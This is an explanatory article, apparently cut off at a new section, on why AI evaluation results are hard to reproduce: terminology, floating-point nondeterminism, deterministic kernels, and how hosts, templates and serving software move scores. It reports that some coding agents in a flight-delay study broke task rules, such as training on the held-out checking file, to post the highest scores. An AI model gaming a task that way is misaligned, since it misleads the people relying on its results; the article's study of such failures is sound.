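# Reproducibility of AI model evaluation results

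## What does it mean to reproduce an AI evaluation result?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or enables people to do. Its result is reproducible if another team, using the same data, code and conditions, gets a consistent result. The models discussed here are general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers use evaluation results to decide what safeguards a model needs, and European Union law requires evaluations of the most advanced models. Most people who rely on a result never saw the test run, so it matters whether others could repeat it and what they would find.

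### What a second team would need

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) tested coding agents, which are language models inside programs that let them read files, write code and run it. Each agent received a working script that predicts whether a US airline flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and had to improve its predictions. When the agent stopped, the researchers scored the final script on a million unseen flights. The score is the chance that the script gives a late flight a higher risk of delay than a punctual one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The starting script scored 0.7148. The researchers ran the test 584 times, with various pairings of program and model.

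Suppose another team wants to check their numbers. It would need:

- The model version. What a language model does depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and a developer can change the weights while keeping the name. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They did not run the models themselves, though. They sent requests to endpoints, the online addresses through which a company runs a model for its customers.
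- The questions, which here means the flight data: 100,000 flights from 2005 for training, 100,000 from 2006 on which an agent could check its progress, and the hidden million, also from 2006.
- The prompts, meaning the written instructions, including the rules about which file the script may learn from.
- The scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and retries. The study covers six of these and gives the exact version of each, down to Claude Code 2.1.268.
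- The settings. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each next token; at zero the model always takes the likeliest. Another setting controls how much some models reason before they answer. Budgets belong here too: each agent could run 40 experiments of up to 120 seconds.
- The grader. In this study it is ordinary code. In many other evaluations a second language model marks the answers, and then most of this list starts over for that model.
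- The hardware, because a slower machine gets less done in 120 seconds.
- The analysis code, which turns hundreds of runs into averages and, in this case, also flagged runs that might have broken the rules.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka published their data, their code and every script that an agent delivered. They also recorded the model names, but the companies running the endpoints chose which build of each model to serve and could change it at any time. As a result, nobody outside those companies can now tell exactly which builds the agents used.

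Government testers have drawn up a similar list in *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the EU. The guide advises evaluators to record the model version, provider, code version, prompts, settings and scoring rules. It also advises them to keep full transcripts, which are complete records of a model's inputs, outputs and actions in each test run. For elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance with better prompts, tools or extra computation, evaluators should note each thing they tried, why they tried it and how it affected the score. Without these notes, a second team could rerun the test from the final prompt but couldn't judge whether the first team had tried hard enough.

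The flight task is a small benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are the easiest evaluations to rerun because a team can in principle copy everything in them. Red-teaming is open-ended testing in which people or programs search for failures. It has no fixed set of tasks to copy, because where the testers look next depends on what they have just found. An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. A second team can't repeat it with the same participants under the same conditions, because they are no longer as inexperienced as they were the first time.

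### Where the definition comes from

The definition of reproducibility grew out of work with seismic recordings. In the early 1990s, the geophysicist Jon Claerbout and others began using "reproducible research" to mean a study that comes with all the data and code behind its analysis. Claerbout worried that a small mistake in code can produce a serious error in a published result. If researchers routinely shared their files, others could redo the computation.

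Other fields adopted the vocabulary and used it in contradictory ways. The US Congress eventually directed a study of the matter, which led to the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). The report distinguishes four questions about a result: whether the data and analysis are open enough to check, whether they support the result when checked, whether a new study of the same situation would find the result again, and whether the result would hold in other situations. Reproducibility covers the first two questions and means getting consistent results with the original data, methods, code and conditions of analysis. Replicability covers new studies of the same question that each collect their own data.

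Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, applied almost the same definition to general-purpose AI, with "evaluation conditions" in place of conditions of analysis. They also listed what a developer should release or document, including the input data, the code, the hardware and software libraries, the elicitation methods, and the random seed, which is the starting number that makes a computer's random choices repeatable. Where a step involves chance that nobody can repeat, they want the developer to release its outputs as well. They said reproducibility may not suit every type of evaluation, but a team that goes without it should carefully justify why.

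The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which AI developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, uses a slightly altered version of the same wording in its glossary. It defines reproducibility as the ability to obtain consistent evaluation results from the same input data, computational techniques, code and evaluation conditions, so that other researchers and engineers can validate or improve on them.

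The word "ability" sets a weak requirement, because a result can count as reproducible even if nobody has reproduced it. According to the glossary, a developer may show reproducibility through a successful rerun by an independent third party, but also through peer review, by securely giving the AI Office enough data, code and documentation, or by using publicly available interfaces and tools. The National Academies' committee had noticed the same ambiguity in computational science, where some people call a study reproducible once the files are available and others only once somebody has used them. The difference is large for a reader who wants to know whether a score is right. Files that nobody has opened offer some reassurance, because the developer has made it possible for others to catch a wrong score, but they don't provide a second measurement.

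### Repeat run, reproduction, replication

From here on, a repeat run means the same team running the same test again. A reproduction means a different team rerunning a test with the original data, code and conditions. A replication means a different team testing the same claim with new data or its own materials.

In the flight study, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did repeat runs, testing each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. Another laboratory would be attempting a reproduction if it downloaded their files and ran the same agents, and a replication if it wrote its own task using hospital admissions data and asked whether coding agents vary as much from run to run.

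Many authors use these words differently, and some swap their meanings. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing researchers that publishes many of the field's papers, attaches badges to articles whose results others have confirmed. When it introduced the badges in 2016, it used "replicated" and "reproduced" in the opposite way from most other sciences. It later swapped the terms, as ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains, but didn't change the badges it had already awarded. So a "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 means the same thing as a "Results Reproduced" badge from 2021.

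| What happens | Term from here on | National Academies | ACM, 2016 to May 2020 | ACM, since May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same team runs the same test again | repeat run | repeatability (a term from metrology, the science of measurement) | repeatability | repeatability |
| A different team uses the original materials | reproduction | reproducibility | replicability | reproducibility |
| A different team uses new data or its own materials | replication | replicability | reproducibility | replicability |

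Even the corrected definitions fit AI models badly. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tried to rerun published studies that had used OpenAI's models. ACM's definition of reproduction requires the same measuring system under the same operating conditions, which they could not guarantee because the models may have changed since the original studies. Replication did not fit either, because they had not built their own materials, so they used the two terms interchangeably. It seems more useful to call such an attempt a reproduction and state which condition could not be met.

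The word "evaluation" also has no settled meaning. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses it to mean a set of tasks, but notes that others call that a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing. Here, it means the whole activity.

### Reproducible is not the same as right

Paskov and colleagues list reproducibility alongside three other qualities of a good evaluation. Internal validity means the result is true of the test setting and does not come from a flaw in the method. External validity means the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Portability means different organisations can easily run the test on their own machines. The EU Code requires reproducibility and both kinds of validity, and it places repeat runs under internal validity. A developer that reruns its own test many times under varied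 conditions is showing that its result is sound, whether or not anyone else could obtain it.

The National Academies illustrate the difference with an archery target. Three arrows in a tight cluster near the edge are precise but inaccurate. If nobody knows where the bull's-eye is, a tight cluster doesn't show that the arrows are close to it, because the archer may be making the same mistake each time. A successful reproduction is like another arrow in the cluster, so it doesn't by itself show that the original result was accurate.

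Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka report a mistake of this kind in their flight study. The instructions told the agents that the departure time in the data was the scheduled time, but it was the actual departure time, which nobody forecasting a delay could know in advance. When the researchers retrained delivered scripts from scratch, the scores they checked moved by only about 0.0002. Another team with the same files should therefore get the same numbers, but it would be wrong to take them as a measure of how predictable flight delays are. Comparisons between agents are still valid, since all of them had the same faulty field. Similarly, if test questions or answers have reached a model's training data, which is known as contamination, the model will tend to score too high for every team that tests it.

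A result can also be sound but hard to obtain again. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared a larger model with a smaller one from the same family, over about 150 runs each. The larger model scored 0.0091 higher on average, a gap of 7.1 standard errors, which is far more than chance would produce. But individual runs varied so much that, with one run of each picked at random, the smaller model would score higher 28 percent of the time. A second team with money for only one run of each could easily "refute" a finding that is almost certainly correct for the models as served that week. Even with money for 300 runs, the team could not know whether the endpoints still served the same builds.

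The National Academies' committee found that when researchers share their data and code, others should generally be able to recompute the results, whereas even a rigorous and openly reported study may fail to replicate. The first part of this finding does not reliably hold for evaluations of hosted models, because the model runs in a company's data centre and researchers cannot share it. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026) describes a benchmark that generates simulated scientific data and questions about them from a seed. Its reproducibility statement promises exact reproducibility for the questions and correct answers, given the same software and hardware, but only partial reproducibility for the models' scores, because users of a proprietary model do not fully control how it samples its answers or what changes behind the endpoint.

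### Is an exact rerun worth having?

Some researchers doubt that it is. In the late 2000s many people in machine learning wanted authors to submit all their code and data with each paper, so that others could repeat the experiments exactly. Drummond (2009), in *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, argued that this would cost a great deal of work and achieve little. (Drummond's title has the terms the other way round: "replicability" there means the exact rerun.)

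Drummond argues that researchers should "replicate the result not the experiment", because a second experiment has more power the more it differs from the first. By this reasoning, an exact rerun is the weakest reproduction. Drummond infers this from an example in the history of science. In 1671 the astronomer Ole Rømer noticed that the timing of the eclipses of Io, a moon of Jupiter, depended on where the Earth was in its orbit, and concluded that light takes time to travel. Many contemporaries preferred other explanations, such as some peculiarity in how Jupiter interacts with its moons. Repeating the observation would not have persuaded them, because their explanations predicted the same eclipses. More than fifty years later, James Bradley's work on small shifts in the apparent positions of stars persuaded most scientists. Bradley's method had almost nothing in common with Rømer's, and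 a finite speed of light explained his results too.

Drummond argues that an exact rerun could be useful for catching fraud, but that fraud is too rare in machine learning to justify the effort and that policing it would make researchers distrust one another. A reviewer who confirms that a paper's scripts produce its tables has done little to validate the work.

The historical half of this argument is persuasive, and the flight study supports it. A rerun from the same files could not have shown that the departure time was mislabelled, but a team that built its own dataset from airline records might well have noticed.

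The claim about fraud is weaker, because it leaves out honest error, which was Claerbout's reason for wanting the files. When two different experiments disagree, it is hard to tell whether somebody made a mistake or whether the difference between the experiments matters. When the same materials give a clearly different number, there are far fewer possible explanations. In the flight study's main set of 312 runs, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka traced how every delivered script used the data and found ten that had broken the rules, for instance by training on the labelled file meant only for checking progress. Those ten included the seven highest scores, and without them the best score fell from 0.8293 to 0.7695. An outsider would need the scripts, not just the paper, to make the same check. The check involves reading the code rather than running it, since a rerun of the top script would presumably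 have confirmed its score, but sharing the scripts makes both possible.

Reruns also expose selective reporting, in which a team publishes only the runs it likes. In the comparison between the larger and the smaller model, the smaller one wins 28 percent of single-run comparisons, so a team that wanted it to win could repeat the comparison until it did, which would take fewer than four attempts on average. A few reruns by someone else would probably reveal the selection. The proposals that Drummond attacked aimed at exact duplication, but an AI model's answers usually involve some chance, so even a faithful rerun is a new sample and provides information that a duplicate would not.

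ACM took a middle position when it set up its badges. An early version of its *Artifact Review and Badging* calls rerunning a study with the authors' own materials "a weak form of reproducibility" but still an important first step. *Reproducible Research* (2012), a reply on R-bloggers to a later paper by Drummond, accepts nearly all of the objections but still favours reproducible research.

How much Drummond's objection matters for AI evaluations depends on the claim being tested. Bradley could check Rømer's claim by observing stars because the speed of light does not depend on how it is measured. A claim that a model scored 71 percent with a certain scaffold and budget is only about that setup, so the only direct way to check it is to recreate the setup. This is worth doing if a developer or regulator is going to act on the score. A broader claim, such as that a model cannot help a novice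 carry out a cyberattack, is more like Rømer's. For that kind of claim, a different test that reaches the same answer should count for more than a tenth run of the original test.

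## Why can the same model answer the same question differently?

Some of the randomness in a model's answers is deliberate, and a tester can often remove it by setting the temperature to zero. The rest remains even at that setting, because it is a side effect of how computers add numbers on a busy server.

### From scores to a chosen token

A language model takes the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which often contains more than 100,000 tokens. Software then converts the scores into probabilities by dividing each score by the temperature, raising the number e to the power of the result, and scaling the values so that they add up to 1. Suppose there were only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities would be 73 and 27 percent. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would change them to 88 and 12 percent, and raising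 it to 2 would change them to 62 and 38 percent.

To choose a token, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. In the example at temperature 1, any number below 0.73 gives the first token. The software adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes new scores, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

With a fixed random seed, the software draws the same numbers in the same order each time, so even a randomly drawn answer should be repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the usual sampling function in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, does not give repeatable draws when a server handles many requests together. SGLang, a program for running models on servers, now has a function that derives the random numbers from each request's own seed.

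At temperature zero, the software always takes the top-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. The weights and the question don't change between runs, so the scores should be the same, and so should every token of the answer.

A model's answers to the same question often differ even at temperature zero, where they should in theory be identical. Horace He's September 2025 post for Thinking Machines Lab, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, describes a test with the open-weight model Qwen3-235B. He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended by giving Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 of them placed the birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

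Hosted models vary as well. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the same data-analysis task, ten times for each combination of settings. Even at temperature zero, some runs led to different conclusions about the same research question.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result, unlike in exact arithmetic. For example, suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1004, which it stores as 1000, then loses the second 4 in the same way and ends with 1000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1008, which it stores as 1010.

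The number formats that AI models use have the same problem. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares three of them. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. FP16 also uses 16 bits but reserves more of them for precision, and the 32-bit FP32 keeps about seven digits. One example adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives a total of about 1.0078, but adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

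A model's scores come from a very large number of such sums, which run on graphics processors (GPUs). The order in which the terms are added depends on how the software divides the work, which in turn depends on how much work there is. Servers process requests in batches because this is much faster. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request that needs the sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. When the request is alone in its batch, the software splits the sum between two units of the GPU to keep both busy, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). In a batch of four requests, there is enough work for each unit to handle whole sums, so one unit computes ((a + b) + c) + d. The two results may differ in their last digits.

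The same model can answer the same question differently because the server's other traffic changes the batch size, which an individual user can neither see nor control. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would return the same answers. Yuan and colleagues give another popular explanation, that the GPU's many parallel threads may finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab disagrees, arguing that the operations in ordinary text generation do not depend on which thread finishes first. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time. Yuan and colleagues' measurements fit the batch-size explanation well, since the researchers varied the batch size and the hardware and did not rely on threads finishing at different times.

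The number of GPUs can also change a model's answer. To run a model faster, engineers often split each layer's weights across several GPUs. Each GPU adds up its own share of the terms before the results are combined, so two GPUs group the terms differently from four. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-8B on one, two, four and eight GPUs. Changing only the number of GPUs moved its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems by more than 4 percent. Switching to a different type of GPU can have a similar effect, because GPU types may use different built-in instructions for multiplying matrices.

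### How a rounding error becomes a different answer

Most rounding errors change nothing, because the leading token is far enough ahead. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues give the probabilities at a point where two BF16 runs of the same question parted:

| Next token | Probability in one run | Probability in the other run |
|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |

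At temperature zero, the software picks the most probable next token, even if another is almost as probable. The top token differed between the two runs, so one answer continued with "know" and the other with "have". After that, the model was continuing a different text in each run.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly answers diverge. They sent 350 requests to the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, then sent them again as simulated traffic so that the server would batch them. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but most pairs then differed again almost immediately. Differently worded answers often reach the same conclusion. But a reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, so it encounters many more near-ties between possible next tokens, and an early change in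 which token it picks can lead to a different line of argument.

### How much scores can move

Yuan and colleagues tested whether all this affects benchmark scores. They ran two reasoning models and two ordinary ones, all with 7 or 8 billion weights, at temperature zero on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. They ran each model on each set under 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests, and repeated every configuration in each of the three number formats.

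The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, across the 12 configurations for two of the benchmarks. AIME'24 has 30 problems from a mathematics competition, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

| Model | AIME'24: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | MATH500: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
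| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (ordinary) | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (ordinary) | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The standard deviation was 9.15 points, so the gap between the best and worst configurations was even larger. Even on one type of GPU, where the standard deviation was only 5.4 points, the model in the top row solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 problems in BF16, while in FP32 it solved 13 every time. A second team using different hardware could easily have concluded that the original score was wrong, even after copying every setting that papers usually report.

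The standard deviation of 9.15 points is an extreme case because each AIME'24 problem is worth 3.3 points, so a few changed answers change the score a lot. On MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point, even though 99.6 percent of the questions got at least two different responses across the 12 configurations. Most of those differences evidently cancelled out or didn't affect the final answer. FP32 doesn't remove all the variation. On the hardest programming set, about 24 percent of this model's FP32 answers still diverged, although accuracy hardly changed. Yuan and colleagues tested only models with up to 70 billion weights, but the Feynman test shows that a much larger model's answers can also diverge at temperature zero.

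Yuan and colleagues also tested random sampling at a temperature of 0.7. For the model in the top row, they averaged 16 runs of AIME'24 in each of six configurations. The averages had a standard deviation of 1.72 points in BF16 and 1.18 in FP32. With 64 runs, BF16 had the smaller standard deviation, at 0.37 points compared with 0.74 in FP32. They attribute this reversal to the small number of problems, and still conclude that BF16 may need substantially more runs to give the same confidence as FP32.

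The AIME'24 figures give that conclusion little support. Once a flipped token changes the course of a sampled answer, the rest of the answer is in effect a fresh random draw. With 30 problems, fresh draws alone can produce a standard deviation of up to about 2.3 points for an average of 16 runs, or 1.1 points for 64. All the AIME'24 results are within those limits. On MATH500, BF16 averages varied more than FP32 averages for all four models, probably because FP32 more often preserves the same draws across configurations. So rounding seems to change the draws rather than add a separate error to them.

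### The remedies and what they cost

Yuan and colleagues' simplest remedy is to compute in FP32. The order of addition still changes, but the rounding errors become so small that they rarely flip a token. FP32 needs about twice the memory and running time of BF16. Their own method, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one at a time, just before each calculation. It needs 34 percent less memory than full FP32 and was about as stable in their tests. The calculations are still 32-bit, so LayerCast saves only memory.

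Thinking Machines Lab keeps the order of addition constant instead. A GPU carries out each operation with a small program called a kernel, and a batch-invariant kernel adds the terms of a request in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. The kernels are slower because the software can no longer choose the fastest way to divide each sum. In a separate speed test, a server that normally finished 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds took 55 seconds with the first version of the kernels and 42 seconds with an improved version.

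Other developers adopted the idea quickly. Within weeks, SGLang added a deterministic mode, which was about 34 percent slower on average in LMSYS's tests. vLLM, another popular program for serving models, also has a batch-invariant mode, which vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes as a beta feature. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into the system that trains DeepSeek-V4.

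Estimates of how much deterministic output slows a model vary widely. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8 percent more delay with its own deterministic kernels. Zhao and colleagues tested vLLM's batch-invariant mode on much larger models than LMSYS had used, and it cut output per second by up to 74 percent. Gond and colleagues found that a single request for deterministic output slowed every other request in the batch. Their server produced 931 tokens per second with 11 ordinary requests, but only about 415 when one of the 11 required determinism. These teams used different models, hardware and kernels, so an evaluator can't predict the slowdown on another system from any one of these figures.

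Newer methods for getting deterministic output slow the server less. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels and fix the batch size, filling empty places with dummy tokens. They run the first stage of processing on each new prompt separately. This produced between 15 and 324 percent more text per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It works best when the server is full, which suits a benchmark with thousands of questions. Gond and colleagues let the server generate text as usual, then recheck it in fixed-size blocks and redo whatever fails the check. Only requests that need determinism have to go through the recheck.

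A "deterministic" mode may not cover every case. The original batch-invariant kernels did not cover a change in the number of GPUs, and Zhang and colleagues wrote new ones that add in the same order on one GPU or eight. Qin and colleagues then tested the vLLM and SGLang modes by comparing the models' raw scores bit by bit. For Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed every test. For Gemma3-4B, both programs' modes failed some comparisons in every category. With one of vLLM's settings, only 193 of 296 comparisons between batches matched. vLLM's list of tested models includes a Gemma 2 model but no Gemma 3, so the failures may reflect limited coverage more than a bug. A mismatch in the last bits also need not change any token. Still, an evaluator who relies on such a mode should test it on the model being evaluated.

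### What a user of a hosted model can do

Only whoever runs the server can set up FP32, LayerCast or batch-invariant kernels. That could be a developer testing its own model, or anyone who downloads an open-weight model and has enough GPUs to run it. Customers who send questions to an endpoint, as Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did in the flight study, can't set them up.

Customers can use only the settings the provider offers, which may not include temperature. Cui and Alexander found that GPT-5-mini accepted only its default temperature of 1, and that GPT-5.2 accepted a temperature setting only with its built-in reasoning switched off. An evaluator who turned off reasoning to make results more repeatable would be testing a weaker system than the one most people use. Some providers offer a seed. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, note that OpenAI has offered one,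 along with an identifier that helps users notice changes to the system behind the endpoint, but has promised only "mostly consistent" output. For most hosted models, the practical approach is therefore to run the test several times and report the spread.

### Should evaluators want identical answers?

Joshi and colleagues argue that a language model assigns different probabilities to a range of possible answers, and that forcing it to give one answer per question hides most of what an evaluator needs to know. They distinguish three kinds of stability. Bitwise determinism means that every run gives exactly the same output. Distributional reproducibility means that the outputs vary but their frequencies stay the same. Semantic stability means that the wording may change but the meaning stays the same. They want evaluators to aim for the second and third kinds, and to reserve bitwise determinism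 for jobs such as debugging, checking that an update has broken nothing, and some scientific audits.

One experiment compared two ways of testing 17 models on four language-understanding tasks. The first takes a single answer at temperature zero. The second takes a majority vote over ten answers drawn at a moderate temperature, such as 0.7. The questions were then reworded without changing the correct answers, to measure how much of its original accuracy each model kept. Almost every model kept more of its accuracy with the majority vote on almost every task. Claude, for example, kept 85 to 91 percent with voting and 79 to 82 percent without.

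This experiment compares one answer with a vote among ten, so the advantage may come from the voting, and the result doesn't show that deterministic computation does harm. The experiment also doesn't distinguish always taking the top token from always adding in the same order. Batch-invariant kernels do only the second, and they work at any temperature. vLLM's example uses a temperature of 0.7 with a fixed seed. An evaluator could draw ten answers with ten recorded seeds and take the vote, and a second team with the same setup could regenerate all ten exactly.

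The variation at temperature zero is also not a good measure of a model's uncertainty. In the Feynman test, "New York City" appeared in 0.8 percent of answers. But a rounding error could only have changed the choice if "New York City" and the more common continuation were almost tied, so ordinary sampling at temperature 1 would probably have produced them about equally often. The 0.8 percent mostly reflects which batch sizes occurred on the server. Joshi and colleagues want variation to reflect the model's uncertainty and not uncontrolled numerical noise, which is a reason to remove the noise and keep the sampling.

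Their warning about safety tests is much stronger. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in one of every 100 sampled answers to some request. A single run at temperature zero will probably miss this, and on a deterministic server a second team will get the same answer and miss it too. The result would be reproducible but falsely reassuring. Yuan and colleagues, who did more than most to document the numerical problem, also recommend random sampling with several runs where possible, and suggest FP32 when only one run at temperature zero is feasible.

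Determinism makes it easier to check whether two laboratories are using the same setup. When their sampled answers differ, the cause could be chance, rounding, a different prompt or a different model. If both use the same seeds, hardware and software, in a deterministic mode they have verified for that model, they can rule out chance and rounding, and a single mismatched token shows that something else differs.

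## Which details of the test setup change the score?

GPQA-Diamond is a benchmark of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, each with four options. If two teams test the same model on it and report different scores, rounding errors could explain some of the gap, but the teams may also have made different choices at every step between the question and the score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, examined these steps in a December 2025 analysis.

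### Writing the request

A model never receives the bare question. The team puts it into a template, which usually comes from a benchmark library. Epoch AI compared four libraries:

| Library | Asks for step-by-step thinking | Answer format | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | yes | not specified | 0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | yes | last line reads "Answer:" and a letter | 0.5 |
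| OpenAI's gpt-oss | no | a letter | 1 |
| Groq's openbench | no | last line reads "Answer:" and a letter | 0.5 |

When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, the model's average score ranged from 74 to 80 percent. The test has only 198 questions, so that range is not statistically significant, and repeat runs of a single setup varied about as much. Prompt wording probably matters little for a modern reasoning model on a test this simple.

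Small changes to the prompt can change the score a great deal. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, placed the same five examples before each of 1,000 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and changed only the order of the examples. Qwen3-8B scored between 35.8 and 69.8 percent. This result covers one model and five orders, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models and found one whose template contained a literal placeholder where the answer should go. Four of the models failed on this template, including two that returned mostly empty answers and one that copied out the placeholder. All four gave valid answers once the researchers removed it.

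The request also sets a limit on how many tokens the model may write. Verma varied this limit on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, again with Qwen3-8B:

| Token limit | Answers cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

In a separate comparison, raising the output limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed only seven of the 1,319 answers, so the exact limit has little effect once nearly every answer can finish.

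Some benchmark code still assumes that a model will reply with a single letter, and cuts off longer answers. Berriche and colleagues found that the cybersecurity benchmark SecEval allows only five tokens per answer. Microsoft's Azure service rejects any limit below 16 for GPT-5.4, so every request failed. The scoring code then searched the error messages for answer letters, which produced a score of 0.3 percent. With a limit of 16, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4 percent. Another benchmark stopped each answer at the first line break, which Qwen3.6 reached while it was still reasoning. Letting the model finish and removing the reasoning before scoring raised its score by 85.9 points.

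### Choosing a host

Two teams testing the same open-weight model may well send their requests to different hosting companies. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through various hosts and kept everything else the same. According to the description of Epoch AI's charts in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, GLM-4.6 scored around 80 percent with the best of 15 hosts and below 40 percent with the worst.

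Failed requests explain much of this gap. Some hosts refused requests because they had received too many, and others returned empty answers or cut them off below the advertised token limit. Epoch AI retried each question up to three times and marked it wrong if it still failed, which it normally avoids when it publishes scores. A team that kept retrying until every request succeeded would have found much smaller differences between hosts. The host Fireworks was among the best when Epoch AI called it directly, but it returned errors and truncated answers when called through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts. (OpenRouter paid for the experiments on its platform.) Requests sent through OpenRouter to Amazon's hosting service lost the setting for reasoning effort, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels.

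A company that hosts a model may alter it, for example by storing the weights with fewer digits to save money or by adding a hidden watermark to the text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way for customers to check for such changes. They sampled about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts, both from the host and from the published weights, and counted how often two answers to the same prompt had the same character in the same position. If answers from different sources match less often than answers from the same source, by more than chance would explain, the host is not serving the published model.

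In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested whether 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models matched Meta's weights. Eleven endpoints, from five of the nine companies, failed. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and its version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. No audit cost more than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang, one of Gao's co-authors, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

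These results are more than two years old, so they are weak evidence about any particular company now. A failed test doesn't necessarily mean a lower benchmark score, because a host can change how a model writes without making it less accurate. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. A pass doesn't prove that the weights are identical either, since the test detected a typical alteration only about 77 percent of the time in simulations.

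The program that runs a model can change its score, even when the weights are identical. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five such programs with a reference version, using the same weights, prompts and GPU and a temperature of zero. On GSM8K, a small DeepSeek reasoning model scored 78.5 percent with the reference and 61.9 percent with Ollama, a program popular for running models on personal computers. The variation between programs comes partly from numerical differences and partly from default settings that a user could correct. The choice of program also changed the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, by up to 8.9 points. A safety result may therefore not hold when another company runs the same weights on its servers.

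A fault in the serving software can look exactly like a weak model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes one such fault. The test sent 4,000 requests to Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and counted valid tool calls, the structured messages that tell a model's scaffold to run something. The model produced about 1,290 on Moonshot's own service but 218 on vLLM. The main cause was that vLLM left out the marker for the start of the model's turn, so the model continued the conversation as plain text. Fixing the prompt template raised the count to about 1,000. In *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, Tang and Zheng (2026) found that Ollama rejected tool requests for two models before the models had run, so an evaluator who didn't check why the requests failed would have scored both models at zero.

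Moonshot has since released a set of checks for hosts of its models. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that gaps between Moonshot's service and other hosts were widespread, and that wrong temperature and sampling settings caused many of the odd scores users had noticed. Moonshot competes with these hosts, but its account fits what Epoch AI found.

### Finding the answer in the text

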